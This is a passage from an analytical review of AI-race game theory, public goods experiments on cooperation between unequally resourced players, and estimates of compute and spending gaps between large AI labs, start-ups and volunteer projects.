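In the main version, each extra lab makes the others hurry more, until they reach the 95% limit. In the alternative version, the pressure on each lab peaks at three labs and then eases slightly, because a lab can no longer treat the danger it creates as a shrinking share of the total. The total danger still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

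Gan adds labs that each have as much compute as the others, so the industry's total compute grows with the number of labs. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at a critical market size. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms, for example by splitting one large lab into two medium-sized ones, shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk.

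### A race in which everyone publishes

Gan also considers the case where all labs publish every capability finding immediately, so they share the same knowledge and arrive on the same date. A lab that does extra research helps its rivals as much as itself, so it can no longer improve its odds by hurrying. The research also affects the arrival date and the shared danger in the same proportion, so the lab weighs the full danger of going faster against the full benefit. The hurdle falls to 0.25%, the same as under the common rule, without anyone having to impose a speed limit.

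Gan points out three ways in which real releases differ from this. They come late, which gives the publisher a head start. With Gan's value of *κ*, a six-month delay would multiply the publisher's odds against each rival by nearly 1.6. Labs also withhold some research, which restores the private reason to hurry. Finally, foreign rivals can read what labs publish, which the model leaves out.

The result can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a smaller lead makes the leader less careful, because the two models differ on whether a lead is possible. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, even a tiny lead wins everything, so teams that know almost the same things still gain by skimping on safety. Under Gan's ideal publication, nobody can have a lead. A lab that publishes most of its work some months late may therefore bring its rivals closer without removing the incentive to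 skimp on safety, since the contest continues. Neither model covers this intermediate case, although it is the usual one.

Gan's result does not remove free-riding either. The condition fixes only the average amount of research across the labs, so the pace would be the same whether three labs did equal amounts or one did nearly all of it while the other two read the results. Gan also assumes that research has no downside for the labs except through its effect on the shared pace and danger, and compares a world in which all of them publish with one in which none does. This comparison does not show whether a lab would choose to keep publishing. A lab that quietly stopped while its rivals published everything would have both their findings and its own.

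### Leaders and laggards

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries competing to develop superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. One country starts ahead of the other. Each country either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system fully safe. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's effective capability. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

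Suppose the gap is 0.3, twice what a country can gain by racing, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about who would win (*W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 in the paper's notation). If both countries pause, the laggard has a 5% chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 18%. The formulas imply that the laggard will race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 3.9 times as bad as the prize is good. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does. If the laggard races, the leader has an 82% chance of a safe victory by pausing and 81% by racing, because the 15% danger cancels out the benefit of extra speed.

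The same formulas give the following results at other gaps:

| Gap in capability | Laggard's chance of winning if it alone races | Chance of catastrophe if it alone races | Cost of catastrophe above which it joins a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 12% | 1.6 times the prize |
| 0.3 | 18% | 2.7% | 3.9 times the prize |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 0.003% | 4.2 times the prize |

A weaker laggard is harder to persuade because it has almost no chance of winning by careful work. But its refusal also matters less as the gap grows, and at a gap of 1.0 the leader could ignore it. Inequality causes the most trouble in the middle row, where the laggard is too weak to win by careful work but still strong enough to do harm. A small project that has downloaded a powerful open model might be in that position, though most volunteer groups are probably much further behind.

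When two countries are evenly matched and the harm from a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times the value of the prize, each prefers to pause if the other does. A country will pause while its rival races only if the harm is more than 8.9 times the value of the prize. Between those figures, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. A country that "pauses" in this model can still win, so pausing is more like slow, careful development than a moratorium.

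Roussel and colleagues conclude that players become more willing to pause the more they fear catastrophe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear may have no such effect. In Tan's model, two equal players decide when to deploy AGI, and both suffer the catastrophe no matter who causes it. The loss appears on both sides of the comparison between deploying now and waiting, so it cancels out. A larger catastrophe also widens the range of conditions in which the players deploy at an expected loss.

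The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether waiting makes a catastrophe less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a country that pauses and wins has a safe system. In Tan's model, the players are already in the last stage of a race, and each expects that if it holds back, the other will deploy something just as dangerous. Tan therefore proposes changing the payoffs through liability for unsafe deployment or an agreement to share the prize. Sharing the prize would especially suit a small developer, which has little hope of winning it alone.

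### What keeps two rivals to a safe pace

The developers in these models make a single choice and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead adjust their speed continuously, between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

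The outcome depends on the level of danger, which is a rate per unit of the model's time and has no calendar equivalent. The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, which equal 0.5 and 1 when *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½. Below 0.5, two equal firms cannot keep to a safe pace, since either would do better by racing even if the other raced as well. Between 0.5 and 1, joint racing and joint restraint are both equilibria. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

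Restraint can survive in the middle range because each firm knows that if either one outpaces safety knowledge, both will race from then on. A firm that breaks away gains from its own growth but soon loses part of that gain because its rival grows faster too. If one firm starts slightly ahead, it keeps to the safe pace while the other grows at top speed, and once they are level both keep to the safe pace. A leader already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle won't wait for its rival, because it would give up too much growth while remaining exposed to the danger.

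The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new models for a fixed time before release. A firm can then build a lead before its rival notices, and restraint breaks down if the delay exceeds a certain length. In the numerical example, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger, restraint holds for delays of up to about 0.2 units of time when the danger is 0.7 and 0.6 when it is 0.9. They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the labs could shorten the delay.

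Information about rivals is harmful in *Racing to the Precipice* but helpful in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In the older model, teams act only once, so they can respond to news of a close rival only by taking more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, firms can retaliate against a breach, and knowing this discourages each firm from committing one. Real developers interact repeatedly, which favours the newer result, although a lab that believed it was about to win outright might no longer care about later retaliation.

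### When one budget is a thousand times the other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms have the same top speed. A volunteer group that can never catch up has no way to punish a lab for breaking away. Under their profit formula with a constant danger, a leader with no credible rival keeps to the safe pace only if the danger is above the higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. At a danger of 0.7, two equal firms could restrain each other, but either one would race if it faced only the volunteer group. Threats can therefore sustain mutual restraint only between peers, and a small project can benefit from that restraint but cannot help enforce it.

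This also qualifies the idea that a large lead makes the leader careful. A large lead does have that effect in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, where speed is useful only for beating a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, the leader earns more from a better AI model whether or not anyone is chasing it. Real labs have customers and investors who reward progress, so a lead probably allows them to be cautious without guaranteeing that they will be.

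Gan's formula for arrival dates can be extended to a small project, though Gan does not do so. Suppose a project has a thousandth of a lab's compute, spends the same share on capability research and starts from the same level of capability. Three racing labs finish in 18 months and the project in about 70. Its odds of beating any one lab are about 1 to 50, and its chance of winning the prize is roughly 0.6%. Its entry into the race barely changes the labs' odds, so it gives them almost no extra reason to hurry. The hurdle rises from three labs to four because the fourth is another large lab.

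The project may still be in a hurry. If its existing business is worth a thousandth of a lab's, a month's head start is worth about 7% of everything it stands to gain or lose, compared with 2.5% for a lab. This is because the prize makes up nearly all of the project's stake, while the lab also has a valuable company to protect. The reasoning applies to a start-up that wants the prize, but not to volunteers who would be happy to see someone else build a safe system.

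Gan's result about publication partly holds when budgets are unequal. If one developer's research advances the shared frontier a thousand times as much as another's, it also adds a thousand times as much to the shared danger, and both developers still prefer the same pace. But the assumption that all developers finish at the same time fails, because developers with the same findings but very different amounts of compute would not build the same model on the same day. The richest lab would usually be first, and if a second lab had nearly as much compute, the two would race again, using the same methods.

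Naudé and Dimitri's conclusion that weak teams drop out holds when unequal teams all care about winning and must break even. It is untested for projects that rely on donations, free labour or borrowed models. The models also give little guidance on what would happen if a cheap training method suddenly brought a small project level with the leaders. *Racing to the Precipice* comes closest because capability is assigned at random, but its teams start equal and cannot learn from one another. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), distinguishes a leader from a follower, and in its baseline the follower learns about safety only half as fast, but its players are countries.

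## Experiments on cooperation between unequal players

In the models of sharing and racing, developers calculate their own advantage without error. People in experiments are less predictable. Many contribute to a common fund when they could profit by keeping their money, and many stop when others give too little. Experimenters can also assign budgets at random and observe the effect of the inequality, which nobody can do with real companies.

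### The repeated public goods game

The standard tool is the repeated public goods game. In each round, every player receives an endowment, decides how much to put into a common pool, and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by a factor greater than one and divides the result among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Everyone then sees what the others gave before the next round begins.

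With two players, the first player's payoff in a round is

(*e*₁ − *c*₁) + ½ (*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂)

where *e* is a player's endowment, *c* is the contribution and *p* is productivity, the factor that multiplies that player's contributions. For AI developers, productivity would correspond to the amount of useful shared knowledge that each gets out of a dollar.

Suppose the endowments are 36 and 12 and both productivities are 1.6. Each unit in the pool is worth 1.6 to the pair but returns only 0.8 to the player who gave it, so each player does best in any single round by giving nothing.

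| What the players do | Rich player ends with | Poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither contributes | 36 | 12 |
| Both contribute everything | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Only the poor player contributes everything | 45.6 | 9.6 |
| Only the rich player contributes everything | 28.8 | 40.8 |

Both players do better with full cooperation than with none, but the rich player gains only 2.4 while the poor player gains 26.4. The rich player also has a greater temptation to free-ride, since withholding everything for one round while the other gives earns the rich player an extra 7.2 and the poor player an extra 2.4.

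Repeating the game can deter players from withholding contributions, because the other player may then give nothing in later rounds. In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues calculated how likely another round must be for this threat to work. With the endowments above, the chance must be at least 75% to keep the rich player contributing everything, but only about 8% for the poor player. If both had 24, 25% would be enough for either. The rich player needs a higher chance of another round because the poor player has so little to withhold.

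### The 80% limit

When endowments are too unequal, no threat is strong enough to keep the richer player cooperating. If the two endowments add up to *T*, full cooperation gives each player half of 1.6*T*, or 0.8*T*. A player who holds more than 80% of the total would do better alone. With 40 of the 48 units, for example, the rich player would give up 40 and get back 38.4. The limit depends on productivity, but Hauser and colleagues prove that one exists in a wide class of these games.

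The limit applies to full cooperation, so the players can still exchange smaller amounts when the gap between them is much larger. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units and a project has 1 (the figures are invented), again with productivities of 1.6. If the project gives its whole unit, the lab receives 0.8 from it and loses 0.2 on every unit the lab gives. The lab can therefore give up to 4 units before it is worse off than it would be alone. A norm of giving equal shares of their budgets would fail here, while a norm of giving similar amounts could hold, although it would cover at most 0.4% of the lab's budget.

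Much depends on the assumption that both players benefit equally from the pool. A cheaper training method benefits developers unequally, because it saves more for those that spend more. If the players with endowments of 36 and 12 split the pool proportionally, the rich player would get back 1.2 for each unit contributed and would give everything even without a norm. The poor player would get back 0.4 and would want to give nothing, as in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances. The 80% limit is more relevant to goods that benefit both sides about equally, such as protection from a disaster that would hurt everyone.

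### Who should hold the money

Hauser and colleagues also tested their theory on 436 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paired participants for at least 20 rounds and told them both players' endowments and productivities. In the table, the surplus is a pair's earnings minus its combined endowment, as a percentage of that endowment.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Share of endowment contributed | Surplus |
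|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72% | 43% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49% | 29% |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 73% | 44% |
| Aligned (richer player more productive) | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 74% | 55% |
| Misaligned (richer player less productive) | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 46% | 23% |

When the players were equally productive, unequal endowments reduced cooperation, with rich players contributing 47% of what they had and poor players 54%. When the rich player was also the more productive one, contributions were as high as in the equal pairs, and the surplus was highest.

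However, people were no more generous in that treatment. Pairs with the same productivities but equal endowments contributed almost the same share (73% against 74%). The extra surplus came from moving money to the player whose contributions were worth more, which notably did not discourage either player from contributing.

The payoffs help explain why. Full cooperation would give the rich player 12.5 more tokens a round than no cooperation under aligned inequality, but 2.5 fewer under misaligned inequality. In the misaligned pairs, rich players gave 40% of their endowment while poor players gave 63%, and the rich players often only matched the number of tokens their partners gave. In 12% of rounds both players gave exactly 25 tokens, which was everything the poor player had and a third of what the rich player had. Rich players ended up with 79.5 tokens a round and poor players with 43.5,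 even though each token a poor player contributed was worth more to the pair.

Hauser and colleagues write that cooperation in the misaligned pairs "quickly breaks down", which overstates their result. Contributions in these pairs were already low in the first five rounds, averaging 50% of endowments, and the decline to 44% in the last five was not statistically significant.

Giving the more productive player a larger share of the money helps cooperation only up to a point. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, full cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player holds about 69% of the money, and it becomes impossible above about 93%.

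*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) repeated these five treatments with students at Beijing Normal University, as part of a larger study with 16 treatments and more than 1,600 participants. The two players received endowments of either 24 each or 36 and 12. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus and misaligned inequality the smallest. Both players contributed their full endowments in 44% of rounds under aligned inequality, 26% when only endowments differed and 18% under misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality also produced the largest surplus in groups of four. Online participants and students in a Chinese university laboratory showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one participant pool.

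Reciprocity seems to account for much of the cooperation in both experiments. Players gave more after their partner had given more, and when Wang and colleagues modeled contributions using a preference for fairness alone, the predicted amounts were too small. Players also seemed to compare contributions more as shares of their endowments than as absolute amounts. A rich player who is also productive can accept that comparison, because giving the same share as the poor partner is still profitable.

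Whether AI resembles the aligned or the misaligned treatment depends on whether large labs or small projects produce more shared knowledge per dollar. Some research is possible only with a large lab's equipment. But if small projects find cheap ideas that the labs overlook, the richer players are the less productive ones, at least for that kind of research, and the misaligned result is more relevant.

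### When a group has to reach a target

In the games described so far, every contribution adds something to the pool, much as each published method adds something to common knowledge. Other joint efforts achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. If an open model needs a $100 million training run, raising only $60 million is of no use. Similarly, a pause may do little good until enough developers have joined.

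Wang and colleagues tested this situation with a threshold game, in which each player receives a reward of 20 if the pair's contributions reach a target and nothing if they fall short. Players lose their contributions either way. With endowments of 36 and 12 and equal productivities, the pair has to raise 24 units. If each gives half of their endowment, the rich player gives 18 and the poor player 6, and they end the round with 38 and 26. If they give equal amounts of 12, they end with 44 and 20. Both arrangements leave both players better off than giving nothing, and neither player could gain by changing only their own contribution.

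The players have difficulty choosing between equal amounts and equal shares of their endowments. If the rich player gives 12, expecting equal amounts, and the poor player gives 6, expecting equal shares, they raise 18 and lose all of it. If each instead defers to the other's idea of fairness, they raise 30 and waste 6. Players with the same endowment don't have this problem, because equal amounts are also equal shares.

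In the two-player threshold games, all three treatments with unequal endowments had lower success rates and smaller surpluses than the two with equal endowments. It made no difference whether the richer player was also the more productive one. Pairs failed most often in the early rounds and improved with practice. In groups of four, success rates in the two unequal treatments stayed low throughout.

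Reciprocity helped little, since a player's contribution was only weakly related to what the partner had just given, and in some treatments the relation was negative. This makes sense when there is a target, because the more one partner gives, the less the other has to pay. Under aligned inequality, the rich player paid the whole cost in a substantial number of pairs, which is efficient but hardly a shared norm.

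Wang and colleagues reused data from an earlier experiment for three of the five two-player threshold treatments. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang, Couto and colleagues, 2023) describes that experiment in more detail. About 90% of the pairs with equal endowments reached the target. Among the pairs with unequal endowments, about a quarter settled on giving half each, while others gave equal amounts, gave nothing or fell somewhere in between.

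When asked after the game what they considered fair, participants by far most often answered equal shares. This weakens the explanation that the two sides simply had different ideas of fairness. Most failures in unequal pairs happened because the rich player or both players gave less than half, and only a small minority happened because the poor player alone did. Many rich players apparently knew what most people would call fair and still tried to pay less. Disagreement about fairness may have allowed them to do so.

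The threshold results are discouraging for joint restraint between unequal developers, but AI development differs from the experiment in two ways. The first makes restraint easier. The students could not talk to each other, while AI developers can communicate and set intermediate targets, both of which reduced the harm from unequal endowments in earlier experiments reviewed in the 2023 paper. The second makes restraint harder. A rich player in the threshold game can make up for a poor player who gives too little, but a large lab cannot pause on behalf of a small project that has decided to continue.

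### When players can choose their partners

Players in these experiments could not choose their partners, whereas developers who exchange compute, staff or safety reviews do. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (Stallen, Snijder and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of this choice on 336 people in groups of eight. Each group had two players of each of four types, which combined an endowment of 75 or 25 with a productivity of 1.7 or 1.3. In half of the groups, a computer rotated the partners over 24 rounds. In the other half, players ranked the four types before each round, and the computer paired them by mutual preference as far as possible.

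The most advantaged players have a clear incentive to pair with each other. If both players contribute everything, a rich and productive player gains 52.5 units a round with a partner of the same type, but only 5 with a poor and unproductive partner. The poor and unproductive player gains 55 from that unequal pairing, but only 7.5 with a partner of the same type.

Participants made rich and productive partners their first choice 65% of the time. Rich and productive players mostly chose each other and ended up together in 73% of rounds. Poor and unproductive players were also paired with their own type in 67% of rounds, although they had asked for this in only 17%. Matches between a rich, productive player and a poor, unproductive one lasted 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 9.7 for two rich and productive players. Over time, the less advantaged players asked for the richest partners less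 often, possibly because they expected a refusal.

Choosing partners kept contributions steadier than rotation did. It mainly changed who received the earnings, and did not clearly raise the total. The richest type's share of all earnings rose from 34% under rotation to 52% under free choice, while the poorest type's share fell from 20% to 9%.

Based on this evidence, large labs that can choose whom to help would mostly help one another. Small projects would then depend on resources anyone can use, such as published papers and open weights. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because players knew a potential partner's type but not their past behavior. A small project with a good record may be a more attractive partner than its budget suggests.

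### A race between people

None of these games includes speed or danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants acted as companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

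Each round also paid a small amount. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Only a winner or tied winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

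Under these rules, a player can gain a lot by taking a small risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. A player who switches to Unsafe for one round wins outright if the other doesn't respond. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that single round carries only a 10% risk, and the player's expected payoff rises to about 99 points.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and 64% of the time in a 10% treatment that the researchers added later. That difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison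 but not in the main regressions, which covered 338 participants and controlled for other influences.

The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis after the predictions had failed. How a player's position in the race was related to the next choice depends heavily on the statistical model:

| Analysis | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step ahead | *p*-value |
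|---|---|---|
| All situations together | +11% | between 0.05 and 0.10 |
| All situations, allowing for the player's first choice | +7% | above 0.10 |
| After both players chose Safe | −21% | 0.113 |
| After both chose Safe, allowing for the player's first choice | −26% | 0.048 |
| After both chose Safe, in the preregistered type of model | −25% | 0.064 |

The negative figures mean that players took more risks when they were behind. Only one of the figures is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and only just. They also apply only to the round after both players had chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, a longer lead was instead associated with an estimated slight increase in risk-taking. "Drives" is too strong a word for this evidence, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading these associations as causes.

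The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the fullest regression, players who had just chosen Safe had about 80% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe (*p* = 0.002). In the preregistered type of model, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout, the increase was only about 33% (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore be due to differences between pairs.

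This pattern partly resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm speeds up when its rival does. It is less informative about large labs and small projects because the players started level and moved at the same speeds, so someone half a step behind could catch up in one round. The setbacks also hurt only the winner, whereas the models of an AI race are mostly about an accident that hurts everyone.

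### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race with seven language models as players. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both studies, so this one extends their experiment rather than independently checking it. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, while three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54%, but its choices followed different patterns from people's.

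The effect of falling behind also differed between models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when leading and 33% when in last place, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 84% and 87%. One sentence in the prompt about the company executive's attitude to risk had a far larger effect. Among the models tested on this, changing the description from most cautious to most daring raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points.

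It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to one model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A larger model may do much better. Even so, because a change of wording can reverse the outcome, a simulated race between language models is weak evidence about people and weaker evidence about companies.

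### From participants to companies

The main strength of these experiments is that the experimenters assigned wealth at random. In the AI industry, a lab that shares little may be rich because it shares little, or may differ from small projects in many other ways. In the public goods games, the experimenters changed the endowments and little else, so they can attribute the drop in cooperation to inequality. They can infer much less about how large the drop would be in other settings.

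The most obvious objection is that the stakes were low. The online participants in Hauser and colleagues' experiment earned an average bonus of $1.70, and the Chinese students in the two-player games earned about €9 in total. Stallen and colleagues cite reviews in which larger sums did not change behaviour in some bargaining games but did affect generosity in others. The sums in all of this research were far smaller than the value of a leading AI model.

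The experiments' rules may matter more than the amounts of money involved. Participants received a new endowment every round, regardless of how the last one had gone, so they could not go broke by being generous. A company that gives away its advantage may have less to spend next year, and a volunteer group may run out of money. Participants also knew exactly what each contribution was worth, and a partner could not use the shared benefit to take their customers. Because of these differences, rivals probably share less than the experiments suggest.

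Other differences make cooperation easier for real developers, who can negotiate, sign contracts, build reputations and hire people who care about open research. A company's decision passes through managers, lawyers and investors. They may be more calculating than a student with a few minutes to decide, or they may hold one another to a promise that an individual would break.

Some features of the small project's position are missing from the games. In the public goods experiments that Wang and colleagues ran, every student played both the rich and the poor role, but a volunteer group is always the poor player next to a lab like Google. The players also benefited equally from the public good. In the earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed in 2023, players who received a larger share of the public good often contributed in proportion to that share, which is more encouraging for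 methods that save large labs the most money. No rich player in any of these public goods experiments had more than three times a partner's endowment. That is 75% of a pair's total, just below the 80% limit, so claims about how people behave above that limit are still predictions.

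## Measurements of compute, money and staff

The gaps between AI developers are far wider than the three-to-one ratio in the public goods experiments. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. A volunteer group that rents eight good chips around the clock might pay $137,000 a year, so Anthropic outspends it by about 290,000 to one.

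### What the largest labs spend

Anthropic is the easiest large lab to describe because it plans to sell shares to the public and has to file accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from a filing of 2 November that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blames mainly on expensive short-term compute. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes and has little to do with research. Anthropic also took $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, more than Discovery Loop raised in its first round.

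The same filing lists about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. These commitments are much less firm than a yearly budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that some payments run to 2045 and that $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights. The total also excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that a newer filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. That is a little over $100 billion a year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of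 September, so most of the money must come from future customers and investors.

These commitments probably make it harder for a company to share its work or slow down. Losing customers to a rival does more damage to a company with such bills, so it has more to lose by releasing a useful tool. It also has to pay for any capacity it cannot cancel, even if it slows down.

OpenAI publishes less, but its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's resources, expresses each lab's compute as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these central estimates for December 2025: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google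 DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

These counts are a year old and probably far too low by now, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing about fourfold a year. If a lab's budget grows at that rate while a small project's stays level, the ratio between them will be 64 times as large after three years.

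### Neolabs, universities and volunteers

The table compares other budgets with Anthropic's $40 billion a year. Private start-ups rarely publish accounts, so the table mixes annual spending with one-time fundraising, which makes the ratios only a rough guide.

Volunteer groups and small non-profits rarely publish their compute bills either, so the last two rows are illustrations. They use a price of $1.95 an hour for an H100, which is an estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024 from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A small customer would probably pay more. The university example uses 500,000 chip-hours, the lower bound of the top category in a survey in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). *Resource Democratization* also gives the $2.25 billion proposed for a National AI Research Resource in the United States.

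| Who | Money | Date | Anthropic's yearly compute spending as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion planned for compute in one year | 2026 | 0.8 |
| More than 40 neolabs together | $40 billion raised in total | 2026 | 1 |
| National AI Research Resource | $2.25 billion proposed | 2023 | 18 |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion raised in its first round | December 2026 | 33 |
| University project using 500,000 chip-hours | About $1 million | 2022 survey, 2024 price | 41,000 |
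| Volunteer group or small non-profit renting eight H100s | About $137,000 a year | 2024 price | 290,000 |

Discovery Loop is financially much closer to Anthropic than to the volunteers. Its first funding round was nearly 9,000 times the volunteers' yearly bill. OpenAI accounts for about 56% of the two largest labs' combined compute spending, well below the 80% that Hauser and colleagues derived as the maximum share for full cooperation. Anthropic's share would be about 97% in a pair with Discovery Loop and nearly 100% in a pair with the volunteers. If both sides benefited equally from sharing, partners this unequal could sustain only small exchanges.

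Staff are harder to compare, because published headcounts rarely separate researchers from other employees. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. When spending is scaled to a full year, Anthropic's research compute in 2025 cost about 11 times as much as Z.ai's and 22 times as much as MiniMax's. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and combine staff with other expenses, for a total of $2.9 billion. In this combined category, Anthropic spent about 12 times as much as Z.ai and 16 times as much as MiniMax. The gap in staff spending thus looks broadly similar to the gap in compute spending, although differences in pay could make the gap in headcount quite different.

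### How outsiders estimate a lab's compute

Labs rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI works from indirect evidence. OpenAI said its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so that much power could run about 1.3 million H100s. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so an all-GB200 fleet would equal about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales mix from year to year. This gives the central estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

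Spending provides a check on compute estimates based on power. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100s at plausible rental prices. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100s from spending and 384,000 from power.

The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using chips from Amazon and Google. OpenAI may also have misjudged its competitor's capacity.

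Epoch AI has to estimate how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI labs. The two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it for recommendations and advertising, and Google also rents a large part to customers. Epoch AI must also decide whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, a choice that can change a lab's total by 10% to 25%. The totals measure the chips' theoretical peak speed, so even a perfect count would not show how well a lab uses them.

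OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. According to Epoch AI, five large technology companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A small project can rent from some of the labs' suppliers, but it has to bid against the labs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices during 2026. A large lab can therefore make a small project's research more expensive without using any of the project's work.

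### Two studies of academic research

Companies have replaced universities as the main builders of the largest machine-learning models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 models notable for their citations, historical importance or record performance. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, the share built by university teams alone fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams drawn entirely from industry built about 81%.

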